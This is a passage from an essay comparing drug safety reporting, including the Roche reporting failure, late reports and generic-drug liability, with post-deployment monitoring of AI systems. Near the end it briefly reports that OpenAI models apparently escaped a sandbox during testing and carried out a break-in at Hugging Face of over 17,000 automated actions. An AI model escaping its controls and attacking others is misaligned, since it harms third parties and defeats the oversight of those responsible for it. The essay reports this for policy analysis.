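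Medicines for Europe's *When is a Pharmacovigilance Agreement PVA required for a Marketing Authorization Holder* (2023), a position paper from the trade association for makers of generic drugs, argues that a company does not need a pharmacovigilance agreement when it licenses an off-patent drug to another firm that obtains its own independent licence. It also argues that a company does not need one with a factory named on the leaflet, because the factory's manufacturing procedures already require it to forward any report it receives. The association's members have an interest in limiting the number of these agreements, since they would have to negotiate and maintain them. But the factory example also shows that a duty to relay reports can be simple, because a factory that rarely hears from patients may need little more than an instruction to forward whatever arrives.

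### Reports that do not go through the company

A company could miss a reaction or neglect to report it, so both the EU and the United States let doctors and patients report directly to the regulator. EU member states must encourage these reports and offer patients ways to report other than an online form. Each state decides whether to make reporting compulsory for health professionals. In the United States, doctors can voluntarily report most drug reactions through the FDA's MedWatch programme, but they must report certain reactions to vaccines.

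In the EU, information then goes back to the company through the EudraVigilance database. The national regulator must submit serious cases within 15 days and other cases within 90, and the company must consult those reports in the database. If the reaction followed a mistake in using the medicine, such as a wrong dose, the member state must also make the report available to any national body responsible for patient safety.

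The regulator can compare reports about every company's version of a drug, but it needs the companies to tell it how many people take each one. Ten cases of liver failure would be alarming among 2,000 patients but might be coincidence among two million. Licence holders therefore submit periodic safety update reports, which include sales figures, an estimate of how many people have taken the drug and a new assessment of whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Where several companies sell the same active substance, regulators can align the dates and assess all the reports together. Makers of generics normally don't have to submit these reports unless the regulator asks or the licence requires it.

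### The learned intermediary doctrine

The duty to warn about a drug is separate from the duty to report reactions to it. Courts in most US states apply the learned intermediary doctrine, under which the maker of a prescription drug fulfils its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor who prescribes it. The doctor then decides whether the drug suits the patient and what to tell them. A federal appeals court introduced the phrase "learned intermediary" in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), a case about a drug that had damaged a patient's eyesight.

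The law assigns duties this way because the company knows the drug and the doctor knows the patient. Patients cannot legally get a prescription drug unless a doctor prescribes it, so a warning to the doctor arrives before anyone takes the drug. The doctor can also judge whether a rare risk matters for a patient with a particular medical history.

The doctrine does not protect a company that gave the doctor a poor warning. But the patient must usually also prove that a better warning would have changed what the doctor did. If the doctor testifies that he would have prescribed the drug anyway, the patient's claim will often fail, even though she might have refused the drug had she known the risk.

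Courts have made exceptions where the reasoning does not hold. In *Davis v. Wyeth* (1968), a federal appeals court required a vaccine maker to ensure that warnings reached patients at a mass vaccination clinic, where no doctor weighed the risk for each person. New Jersey's highest court held in 1999 that the doctrine does not protect a company that advertises its drug directly to consumers, although few other courts have followed it. The American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product liability law states the principle more generally, requiring a maker to warn patients directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that health professionals will not be in a position to reduce the risk.

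In the EU, marketing authorisation holders must normally supply a patient leaflet with each medicine, as well as detailed information for professionals, so patients do not rely on their doctors alone for warnings. The FDA also requires patient guides, but only for certain drugs.

### From one patient to a changed label

In a hypothetical case, a woman in Spain takes a new migraine tablet. An Irish company holds the EU licence, and a Spanish partner sells the tablet under contract. After three weeks her skin turns yellow, and she goes to hospital with liver damage.

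Her doctor, who has the first chance to limit the harm, stops the drug. The doctor could report to the Spanish regulator but instead calls the Spanish partner, whose number is on the leaflet. The call on 3 March includes the four necessary pieces of information, so that date becomes day zero for the reporting deadline. The contract gives the partner three days to forward the case to the Irish holder. The holder must send it to EudraVigilance by 18 March, whether or not the partner forwards it on time. The holder must also ask the doctor for blood tests and details of any other medicines, and add the answers to its report.

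One case does not prove that the tablet harms the liver. The holder must keep checking its own data for new or changed risks, and regulators monitor EudraVigilance. By June, a Polish hospital has reported two similar cases and a Portuguese patient has reported one. EMA, the national regulators and the holder must tell each other if they detect a new risk. An EMA committee of safety specialists then assesses the evidence and recommends what to do.

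If the committee concludes that the tablet probably caused the damage, the holder must apply to add a warning to the product information, perhaps with advice to test patients' livers before treatment. The European Commission approves significant changes of this kind for drugs with an EU-wide licence. If patients are in danger, the holder can impose an urgent restriction before the change is approved, but it must inform the authorities at once, and they have 24 hours to object. The holder also sends doctors a letter in terms agreed with the regulators. It must inform the regulators of any public announcement no later than when it publishes it.

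The holder must then monitor whether the measures work. If serious cases continue even though doctors are testing patients' livers, the Commission can suspend or revoke the licence. The holder can also withdraw the tablet voluntarily, but it must tell the regulators why. Wholesalers and pharmacies return the stock, and the holder must still report reactions in people who have already taken the drug.

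In the United States, a distributor named on the label would have five days to forward the case if it chose to report through the applicant. The applicant would then have 15 days to tell the FDA if the label did not already mention such liver damage. The applicant could add a stronger warning immediately and seek the FDA's approval afterwards, but a generic manufacturer would generally have to wait for the original drug's label to change. Since 2007, the FDA has been able to order a new warning if the applicant refuses to add one. It can also withdraw approval if the drug proves unsafe, normally after offering the company a hearing.

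## Where the drug safety assignments failed, and what that shows

In the migraine tablet example, each company forwards the report on time and the regulators act on it, but real companies and regulators have often done worse. Sometimes the rule is at fault because it gives a duty to a company that lacks the power to carry it out. In other cases the rule is workable, but a company neglects it or a regulator does little about the neglect. Legislators can fix a bad rule by redrafting it, but neglect calls for inspections and penalties. A country that copied drug law into AI law without funding these would probably see the same neglect.

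### The reports that Roche did not assess

In early 2012, MHRA inspectors carried out a routine inspection of the British headquarters of Roche, the Swiss drug company. Roche held the EU licences for its drugs, so it had to collect reports of suspected adverse reactions from anywhere in the world. In June, the European Medicines Agency (2012) announced that Roche had found during the inspection about 80,000 reports from the United States, including 15,161 reports of deaths, that nobody had evaluated as possible adverse reactions. Roche's later figures suggested a smaller total, which regulators had yet to verify.

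The reports came from Access Solutions, a programme that Roche's American subsidiary Genentech ran to help doctors and patients with insurance cover and funding for its drugs. The programme used several outside firms, including McKesson, according to the High Court in *Roche Registration Ltd v Secretary of State for Health* (2014). The MHRA concluded that McKesson and Genentech had both received reports of adverse events and had not passed them on. The programme recorded every death, whatever the cause, partly because it had to manage insurance payments and shipments of medicine. Someone closing a dead patient's file for those reasons may never have thought of the death as safety information. The reports did not enter Roche's global safety database (Wise, 2012, *European drug agency criticises Roche for failing to report adverse reactions*), so staff who searched it for new risks could not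 have found them.

In 2013 Genentech discovered about 1.2 million more records from the same programme that might contain safety data. The inspectors had also found problems with about 23,000 suspected reactions in Roche's ordinary reporting system and about 600 from clinical trials.

The European Medicines Agency reviewed the missing information, identified no important new safety concerns, and left its advice on the drugs unchanged. Several of the drugs treat cancer, and many of the patients may have died of their disease. But nobody could have known that the reports raised no important new concerns until someone read them.

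EMA had meanwhile opened an infringement procedure in October 2012 at the European Commission's request. This was the first case under a 2007 regulation that allows fines of up to 5% of a company's annual EU turnover. For Roche, the possible maximum was US$685m (European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine*). EMA finished its report in April 2014, the Commission sent the file back for further inquiry in July 2015, and EMA delivered the final version a year later (European Medicines Agency's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*). In December 2017 the Commission closed the case without a penalty, explaining that Roche had "fully and explicitly recognized" the findings and that its remedies gave sufficient assurance against a repetition (Taylor, 2017, *European Regulatory Roundup*). The MHRA had already decided in July 2012 not to refer its findings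 for a possible criminal investigation.

The failure here was in Roche's performance of the duty, not in the rule that assigned it. The rule made one company answerable for the reports, including those that its subsidiary and contractors received, so nobody had to argue about who was responsible. Enforcement is harder to judge. A routine inspection uncovered the problem, and Roche then had to work through an enormous backlog, which must have been expensive. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis, in *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation* (2017), welcomed the outcome as a sign that the Commission cared more about compliance than punishment. Another company could reasonably conclude instead that it can neglect the duty for years and escape a fine by cooperating once an inspector notices.

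The case was slow partly because EMA had never run such a procedure and employed no inspectors of its own. It relied on the MHRA, which re-inspected Roche in late 2013 and reported its findings to EMA. Roche objected that the MHRA should have warned it that the findings might support a penalty, so that it could take legal advice and claim its right to silence. It lost in the High Court and again in the Court of Appeal (*Roche Registration Ltd v The Secretary of State for Health*, 2015). Even so, the dispute showed that companies have less reason to cooperate with inspectors if the same visit produces evidence for a fine. Roche said companies are normally open with inspectors and accept their findings without much argument.

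### Late reports

Companies also send some reports late. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined about 1.6 million reports subject to the 15-day limit that companies sent to the FDA between 2004 and 2014. About 90% arrived on time. Of the 160,383 late reports, 40,464 involved a patient's death, according to BioPharm International. Almost 40,000 reports took more than six months.

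About 12% of reports of deaths were late, compared with about 9% of other reports. Marinovic told Andrews (2015), in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*, that this was "exactly the opposite of what firms should be doing." There may be an innocent reason, such as the extra time it takes to investigate a death, although the rule lets a company report first and send further details later. The researchers saw no plausible practical reason for a delay of several months, but their data cannot show whether anyone delayed on purpose.

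The true figure may well be higher, because companies supply the dates themselves. A company can record a receipt date later than the actual one, or classify a reaction as not serious so that the 15-day limit does not apply. The FDA has sent enforcement letters about both practices.

A more recent study of medical devices had a similar overall result. The table compares it with the drug study. The device percentages are calculated from figures in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

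| | Drugs, 2004 to 2014 | Devices, September 2019 to December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 15 days | 30 days |
| Reports examined | About 1.6 million | About 4.4 million |
| Late | 10% | 14%, and another 15% had missing or invalid dates |
| Late, among reports of deaths | About 12% | About 7% |

The BMJ Group announcement's figure of over 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline includes reports without usable dates. About 600,000 were demonstrably late. Device makers reported deaths faster than other events, so the pattern in the drug study does not hold everywhere.

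More than half of the late device reports came from three manufacturers and 13 devices. Most companies evidently could meet the deadline, so it is hard to blame the rule. Enforcement looks weak too, because a regulator could have dealt with much of the problem by pursuing those three companies. According to MedTech Dive, one device maker, BD, explained that its reports covered unreported events it had found by going back through 2 million service records from 2018 onwards, and were not delayed customer complaints. As at Roche, the information was in records that the company kept for another purpose.

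In December 2025, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began sending every organisation that reports to EudraVigilance an automatic notice showing how well it had met the reporting time limits. EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) explains that the calculation subtracts the date when the sender says it received its latest information from the date when the report reached the database. This check is easy to run and would quickly reveal a company with thousands of late reports, but it would not detect a company that entered the wrong date of receipt.

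US authorities have punished manufacturers more severely for deliberately withholding safety information than for reporting it late. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified*, a study of 15 drugs and a device, reports that three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines over four of the drugs, partly for failing to inform the FDA and doctors about serious reactions. Sometimes lawyers, not regulators, found the evidence. In 2010, lawyers discovered a manufacturer's 1993 report showing that gadodiamide, a dye for medical scans, had caused fibrosis in mice.

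### Reactions that nobody reports

Many adverse drug reactions are never reported at all. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reports doctors had sent with a fuller count, such as one from a hospital that monitored its patients closely. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Most of these cases never reached a company or a regulator, so the result does not mean that companies were hiding reactions.

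The evidence is mixed on whether doctors report the worst reactions more reliably than milder ones. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin come away. The national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases over six years. At one Australian hospital, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. A committed hospital can evidently do far better than a national average, but hospitals that study their own reporting may also be more diligent about it than most.

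Nobody has a good current figure for how many adverse events go unreported. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, published in 2026, still relies on a 2006 estimate that people report 5% to 10% of reactions, and calls the true extent unknown. For devices, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had encountered an adverse event, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The surveys differed widely, so these averages are rough.

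Incomplete reporting also distorts comparisons. Suppose two drugs each cause 1,000 serious reactions, but doctors report 4% of cases for the first and 8% for the second, perhaps because the second has been in the news. The regulator will receive 40 reports about the first and 80 about the second, and may investigate the wrong drug.

Many countries let doctors decide whether to report side effects, which partly explains underreporting. But requiring reports may not be enough. US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused. In 2016 the FDA described its inspections of 17 hospitals where such events seemed to have occurred. Some had not sent the required reports, and staff often did not know about the requirement or had not been trained in it. Deployers will be in much the same position under the AI Act, because they will have to report incidents to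 the application provider as one small task among many.

Inviting more people to report helps to some extent. Reports to EudraVigilance increased after the EU changed its rules in 2012, but the increase came mainly from patients and other non-professionals reporting reactions that were not serious. In the United States, Ma told Andrews, only about 30,000 of 640,000 reports in 2013 went directly to the FDA. Ma suggested promoting direct reports, which would avoid the companies' delays. Direct reports would not help with reactions that neither the doctor nor the patient recognises.

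Even so, the system finds new risks. In 2025, EMA's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, which are signs of a possible new risk that regulators have checked and think worth pursuing. Reports in EudraVigilance contributed to about 85% of them. By the end of the year, 26 had led to a recommendation to change the information for patients and doctors. A regulator can suspect that a tablet causes liver damage without receiving every case, as long as it can combine the cases it does receive.

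Companies added little to this work when the EU required them to search the shared database. In a pilot that began in February 2018, companies had to monitor EudraVigilance for certain substances and notify regulators separately of any new risk. By December 2025 they had sent 61 notifications. Regulators considered 13 of these valid, and only one led to a confirmed signal. The EU has now dropped the separate notifications. Companies could also report new risks through other channels, such as their periodic reports, so the figures do not prove that they ignored those risks. But the rule seems to have given companies a task that regulators were already doing better.

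### Generic drugs and the power to warn

In the United States, the maker of a generic drug must report reactions but has little power to warn about them. A generic is a cheaper copy of a drug whose patent has expired, and federal law requires its label to match the original's. A generic company therefore cannot strengthen a warning on its own, as the original maker can, though it can ask the FDA to act. Generics fill about nine in ten US prescriptions.

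The Supreme Court considered the consequences in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011). Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy had taken generic metoclopramide, a drug for stomach problems, for several years. Both developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe and often permanent movement disorder. They argued that state law required the makers to give a stronger warning. The Court held, five to four, that federal law blocked their claims, because a company could not strengthen its label and also keep it identical to the brand-name drug's.

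Two years earlier, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court had let a patient sue the maker of a brand-name drug over its warning, because that company could have changed the label on its own. A patient's right to compensation could therefore depend on whether the pharmacist handed over the brand-name drug or the generic. The majority in *Mensing* conceded that this would make little sense to the two women, but said that only Congress or the FDA could change the rules.

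In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the Court extended the protection to claims about a drug's design. Karen Bartlett took generic sulindac for shoulder pain and developed toxic epidermal necrolysis, which left her nearly blind and badly disfigured. A jury awarded her about $21 million. Mutual could not lawfully change the drug's composition or label, but the appeals court reasoned that it could have avoided liability by not selling sulindac. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, again by five to four, because accepting it would let state law defeat almost any federal rule.

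The rule itself failed here, because even well-managed generic companies had no power to add a warning. The Court's ruling was fair to those companies, but it left patients without a claim against the makers of the drugs they took and removed one of the makers' reasons to look for new risks. The FDA proposed in 2013 to let generic makers update their own labels. Critics objected that pharmacies would stock the same drug with different warnings, and the agency withdrew the proposal in 2018.

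Some state courts have tried to solve the problem by holding the original maker liable for injuries from its competitors' copies. The plaintiffs in *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017) were twins who said that generic terbutaline, which their mother took in 2007 to prevent premature labour, had harmed their development. Novartis had made the original drug but sold its rights in 2001. The California Supreme Court held that an original maker owes a duty of care to people who take the generic, because it controls the label that the generic must copy. By four votes to three, the court also allowed the claim that Novartis had negligently failed to update the warning while it still could.

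Massachusetts chose a narrower rule in *Rafferty v. Merck* (2018). Brian Rafferty took a generic version of Merck's prostate drug and suffered sexual side effects that continued after he stopped. According to his complaint, Merck had already changed its warnings about this in several European countries but not in the United States. The state's highest court ruled that people who take generics can sue the original maker only for recklessness, not for ordinary carelessness. A company is reckless if it intentionally leaves a warning out of date even though it knows, or has reason to know, of an unreasonable risk of death or grave injury.

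Most other American courts have rejected even this limited liability. They object that the original maker neither made nor sold the product that caused the injury, and earned nothing from it. The California rule returns liability to the company that had the power to prevent the injury, but it also makes that company liable for injuries to its rivals' customers, perhaps long after it has left the market.

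### Contractors and inspectors

Access Solutions also shows how a safety duty can be overlooked when a company uses contractors. A company normally writes a safety agreement with a partner that it expects will hear about reactions, but it may not think to write one with a firm it hires to sort out insurance claims. Comparing lists of cases each month would not find the missed reports either, because a case that both firms had filed under insurance would be on neither list. A contract can therefore cover every channel the company has thought of and still omit one that receives reports of reactions.

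EU law lets inspectors examine the records of any firm that a marketing authorisation holder employs for safety work, but in practice they may not do so. The High Court judgment quotes an MHRA inspector's email from July 2013 about a possible visit to some of the American contractors that held the newly discovered records. By September, according to Roche's notes of a call with the same inspector, the MHRA did not plan to visit McKesson but might interview some contractors by telephone. The inspectors did spend five days at Genentech that November. A European regulator cannot force an office in Arizona to admit its inspectors, so it depends heavily on what the marketing authorisation holder can obtain for it.

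The MHRA later warned that contracts do not always let the holder manage outsourced work properly, which suggests that Roche's difficulty was not unique but does not show how common the problem is. The European Commission eventually proposed stricter oversight of subcontractors (Pink Sheet, *EU To Tighten Up Some Pharmacovigilance Requirements*), and the rules that followed require companies to revise their agreements and to train and inform outside partners (Mondaq). The change implied that the old rules had left too much to the companies. The new rules are too recent for inspections to show whether they work.

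### How far a model resembles a drug

Several authors have proposed medical regulation as a pattern for AI. The most detailed proposal is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts. It concentrates on how the FDA regulates the riskiest medical devices, and its main recommendation is that regulators should approve foundation models before release. After release, developers and downstream companies would disclose incidents, including near misses, throughout the supply chain, and users would have an easy way to report serious risks. Developers, deployers and hosting services would have to restrict or retire a model that proved harmful.

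The Institute acknowledges that this approach has limits. Only large companies might be able to afford compliance, regulators might depend too heavily on the industry's own experts, and the FDA is used to assessing a product for a narrow purpose. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) makes a more modest comparison, calling drug surveillance the closest analogue for tracking harms that depend on a user's stage of life and may build up over months, such as a teenager's dependence on a chatbot companion.

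Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, is more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argue that FDA-style approval would suit frontier AI poorly if copied without changes, because the product to be approved is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, and many different actors share the work of building and using a model. Their argument concerns approval before sale, but the difficulty of defining the product and the number of actors involved are just as much a problem for monitoring afterwards.

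Every migraine tablet of a given brand and strength contains the same substance, so regulators could combine the Polish, Portuguese and Spanish cases of liver damage as evidence about one drug. But two hospitals with AI dosing assistants might use the same model with different fine-tuning, or the same product before and after an update. If a regulator sorted the hospitals' reports by product name, it could miss a fault that several products share, or blame a version that no longer exists. AI reports would need to identify the model, its version and any modifications, which the person reporting may not know. Medical devices are a closer match than drugs in this respect, because manufacturers update the software in them.

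Modification also weakens the case for holding a single company responsible. The licence holder decides what goes into the tablet and what the leaflet says, so it can answer for nearly everything except how the doctor and patient use the drug. No company in the dosing example has that much control, because the model developer sets the original weights and the software firm chooses the training examples used to modify them.

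AI should be easier to monitor than drugs in one way. A drug's manufacturer has no record of each tablet swallowed, so a regulator hears about some of the injuries and has to estimate from sales how many people took the drug. The companies behind a hosted model can count how often the assistant answered a question, but may never learn what happened to the patient. If someone kept the records, the software firm could search for every patient with failing kidneys for whom the assistant had suggested the full dose of a blood thinner. It could then warn the hospitals about patients whose injuries nobody had reported, which no drug company can do from its own data.

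However, Roche and BD also had records, and both had information about possible harm for years before they examined it. Usage records will help only if somebody has a duty to search them and knows what to look for.

Drug monitoring also benefits from what happens before anyone takes the drug. Clinical trials produce a list of known reactions, so the word "unexpected" in the US rule has a definite meaning. Licensing gives the regulator a named company to contact and a licence it can revoke. A prescriber decides who gets the drug and usually sees the patient again if something goes wrong. Most AI products have no licence and no prescriber. A person who is refused a bank loan may not know that a model was involved, and so would not know there was anything to report. Reports of AI harm are therefore likely to be even less complete than reports about drugs.

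The dosing assistant is unusual in having both a doctor and, in the EU, an assessment before sale, but even it may lack monitoring after release. Medical law does not by itself give an AI product the kind of monitoring that a drug has. Williams and Scurrell cite a 2026 finding that only 9% of AI-based tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after release.

Finally, a drug harms the person who takes it, and a valid report must identify that patient. But an AI agent can harm someone who has never used it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. The victim may be a company, and the important facts may concern how the model escaped its controls, but a form based on drug reports would have no place for either.

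### Which lessons carry over

The lesson from generic drugs applies best to AI, because it does not depend on anything specific to medicines. If a law makes a company responsible for a fault that it has no power to correct, either the company pays for something it could not prevent or, as in *Mensing*, a court excuses it and the victim may get nothing. This is more likely in AI because modifying a model divides control over one product among several companies. A law could avoid the problem by requiring the application provider to tell the model developer what it learns about a fault in the original weights, and requiring the developer to respond.

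The California courts' remedy applies less well to AI models. Generic makers must copy the label exactly, which is the main reason for holding the original maker liable when the warning is wrong. A firm that builds on an open-weight model is free to add a filter, retrain the model or warn its customers. The original developer has some responsibility for a fault in what it released, but it has not prevented other firms from acting. *T.H. v. Novartis* better supports a narrower claim, that a developer may still be fairly answerable after withdrawing support for a model if it knew about dangers and kept quiet about them while other firms were building on the model.

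Roche's failure could easily happen at an AI company, because it arose from the way a large business divides its work. Customers may describe an injury to a support desk, a sales representative or a billing contractor, none of whom thinks of it as an incident report. The EU drug rule deals with this by starting the time limit when anyone working for the licence holder has the basic facts. The AI Act's time limits start when the provider becomes aware, and a provider might argue that its contractor's knowledge doesn't count as its own. An AI law could state that it does count, and require periodic searches of support and service records. It could also have a regulator automatically check how promptly each company reports, which would work as well for software as it does for drugs.

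Doctors have known about drug reactions for generations and still report only a small fraction of them, so legislators should expect most deployers to report an even smaller fraction of AI incidents. Drug regulators can manage with so few reports because they can combine them by substance. AI regulators won't be able to compensate in this way until reports reliably identify the model and version.

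Making one company answer for everything after release does not work, at least for products built from another company's model. Each product could still have one named company that must accept reports from anybody, keep a dated record of them, and forward those that concern another company's part. For the dosing assistant, this would naturally be the software firm, since the hospital already knows its name. The firm would not need to know whether the model's weights were at fault before forwarding a report, just as a distributor in the United States can forward a report of a serious reaction without deciding whether the label already covers it.

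## Who finds out about harm

A software firm can forward a report of harm from its dosing assistant only if somebody has noticed the harm. Supporters of developer-first rules count on the company that trained the model to notice it, because that company may see questions from thousands of customers. Supporters of deployer-first rules count on hospitals and banks, because they deal with the people affected. A statute that divides the duties is based on the assumption that each company notices different harms, while the standard contracts leave monitoring to the customer. There is some evidence on these assumptions, mostly indirect.

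### What each party can see

| Party | Can usually see | Seldom sees |
|---|---|---|
| Company that hosts the model | Questions and answers from many customers, as far as it keeps them | What happened to anyone afterwards |
| Developer of an open-weight model that others run | Public complaints, and whatever users choose to tell it | Questions, answers and outcomes |
| Application provider | Its own product's questions and answers, across all its customers | Outcomes, and changes inside a hosted model |
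| Deployer | What its staff did with an answer, and what happened to the person | Whether other deployers had the same problem |
| Person affected | Their own injury or refusal | Whether AI was involved, and whether it harmed anyone else |

Some harms are visible only to someone who can look across many customers. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of recruitment. If many employers screen CVs with the same few AI systems, the same applicants may be turned down everywhere. Each employer sees only its own rejections, which may look unremarkable.

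A deployer sees outcomes, but often too few to recognise a pattern. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of patients with failing kidneys who take the correct dose of a blood thinner have a serious bleed each year, and that the assistant's error doubles this to 4%. A hospital with 50 such patients should expect one bleed a year without the error and two with it. But even without the error, it would have two or more bleeds by chance in about one year out of four, so two bleeds are no reason to suspect the software. Forty hospitals of this size should together expect 40 bleeds a year without the error and 80 with it. Chance alone would almost never produce 80, so the hospitals' records would provide ample evidence of the fault, but only if someone combined them.

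Neither the model developer nor the software firm can do this from its own records, because neither knows who bled.

### What narrows the developer's view

The developer of a hosted model may see much less than the table suggests. Application providers and users often expect the host to keep their data private, as Stein and colleagues note, though a host may still process it anonymously for safety or commercial reasons. Some business customers buy access with zero data retention, which means the host normally deletes each question and answer after handling the request. If a cloud company hosts the model, as Amazon does with Bedrock, the developer may never receive the questions and answers.

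Privacy law also limits what the companies can share. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats health data as especially sensitive. Normally the hospital group decides how to use its patients' data, and the software firm may process it only on the hospital group's instructions, so the firm could not send patients' dosing questions to the model developer just because the developer might learn from them. The regulation does allow the use of health data to keep medical care and devices safe if EU or national law provides for it, so legislators could permit this sharing.

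Removing names doesn't fully protect privacy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymised data. An age, a weight, a kidney test result and a rare drug might be enough to identify a patient in a small town.

A developer can also study conversations in bulk. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system Clio, which groups similar conversations and then uses Claude to label each group. This can reveal uses that nobody at the company expected. For example, it might show Anthropic that many people ask about drug doses for kidney patients, but not that some of those patients later bled.

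When a model's weights are open, how much the developer can see of its use depends on who runs the copies. If a few cloud companies host the model, they handle the usage data, and a regulator could ask them for it. If hundreds of hospitals run it on their own servers, nobody can easily collect the data at scale. In that case, a legal duty on the developer to monitor use would achieve very little, but the developer could still accept reports from users and search public sources for complaints.

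### What automated monitors miss

Complete records would help only if somebody recognised the harmful answers in them. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024, and an equal number from its other cloud services. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. Automated monitors detected the rest.

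The way these monitors work explains part of the difference. One of them raised an alarm if more than 4% of calls to a service failed within an hour. A model that gives a wrong dose still returns an answer promptly and without an error message, so the call does not count as failed. In 14.5% of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues classified by hand, the service similarly appeared to work, but the answer was poor or the content filter malfunctioned. Users often discovered these incidents. False alarms were also less common among reports from people (6.6%) than among those from monitors (11.0%), although engineers resolved incidents more quickly when monitors had detected them.

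*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites the 38.3% figure as a sign of gaps in automated coverage. That is a fair reading, but the study doesn't support much more. "People" includes Microsoft's engineers and its customers, so the figure does not show how much downstream firms contributed. The share may well have fallen since, because almost half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors had been adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Most of the severe incidents were slow service or failed deployments. The study did not cover injuries and could not count failures that nobody noticed.

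Companies now use automated checks to screen questions and answers as they arrive, analyse suspicious exchanges more slowly afterwards, and review stored logs for anything they missed. These checks work best for dangers that the developer can define in advance, such as help with a cyberattack. A model with good medical knowledge could also check every suggested dose against the kidney function the doctor entered. The software firm is better placed than the developer to run this check, because it knows that every question concerns a dose and which drug reference the assistant uses. A developer that handles millions of questions on every subject would first have to find the ones about dosing.

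Even a developer that fully controls its systems and is best placed to notice a danger can be slow to recognise harm. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, detected the attack of more than 17,000 automated actions and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, about two months before the disclosure.

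### What companies tell investors

It is hard to measure whether makers or users of AI systems are more aware of the risks, because companies rarely publish what their monitoring finds. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) instead checked whether companies had disclosed a type of AI risk before an incident of that type occurred. The companies were registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so they had to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important and could be liable for misleading statements.

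They gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted both into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or false information, and agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after. In 45% of these, it had disclosed the type of risk beforehand. The rate varied with the company's role:

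| Company's role in the incident | Type of risk disclosed beforehand |
|---|---|
| Provided the AI system | 58% |
| Provided and deployed it | 38% |
| Only deployed it | 24% |

In their filings, the companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. The figure does not include anything they told regulators privately.

The table is weak evidence that deployers are less alert to AI risks than the companies that make the systems, because a filing is a poor guide to what a company monitors. If deployers were less alert, a law that relied on them to notice harm would be relying on the least attentive party. But a large company may know about an injury and reasonably conclude that investors would not care. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk for only 8 of its 150 incidents, perhaps because a single incident matters little to a company of that size. A deployer may also cover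 AI failures with a general warning about defective products, which the study would not count.

A company can also warn of a risk without looking for it. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 cases of a company beginning to disclose a new type of AI risk. Only 6% of these disclosures followed an incident of that type at the same company in the previous year. Of all 972, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Most companies seem to have started mentioning AI risks when other companies did, regardless of incidents with their own products.

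The comparison between roles may also reflect which companies are in each group. Tesla had disclosed the type of risk in 93% of its incidents, mainly because it had long warned about crashes involving driver assistance. A private driver does not count as a deployer in the study, so Tesla's crashes presumably raise the figure for companies that only provided a system. Eight companies account for most of the disclosed incidents, and the figures for the other 137 are much lower.

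The study has other limits. The databases depend heavily on news coverage, which favours large English-speaking companies and misses unreported incidents. Language models may have misread some passages. The study counted even a general sentence about inaccurate AI as disclosure, so the true rates of useful disclosure are probably lower. The sample also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

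The main analysis leaves out companies that supplied only a component, such as the general-purpose model inside another firm's product. An appendix includes them as a check, which adds 53 incidents, mostly involving Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The share of incidents whose type of risk the companies never disclosed rises from 50.0% to 50.1%, which supports the study's overall result. However, the appendix gives no separate rate for suppliers, and another 23 links could not be tested. It also excludes private developers whose models are inside many other firms' products. It therefore does not show whether model developers know more about harm than the firms that build on their models.

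The study better supports the conclusion that the public can't rely on companies to disclose harm in their financial filings. Disclosure was especially rare for harm to society as a whole, such as disinformation. Companies never disclosed the relevant type of risk for 98% of incidents in that broad category, compared with 33% for system failures. A company has little financial reason to mention a harm that nobody can sue over.

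### Pooling usage and incident data

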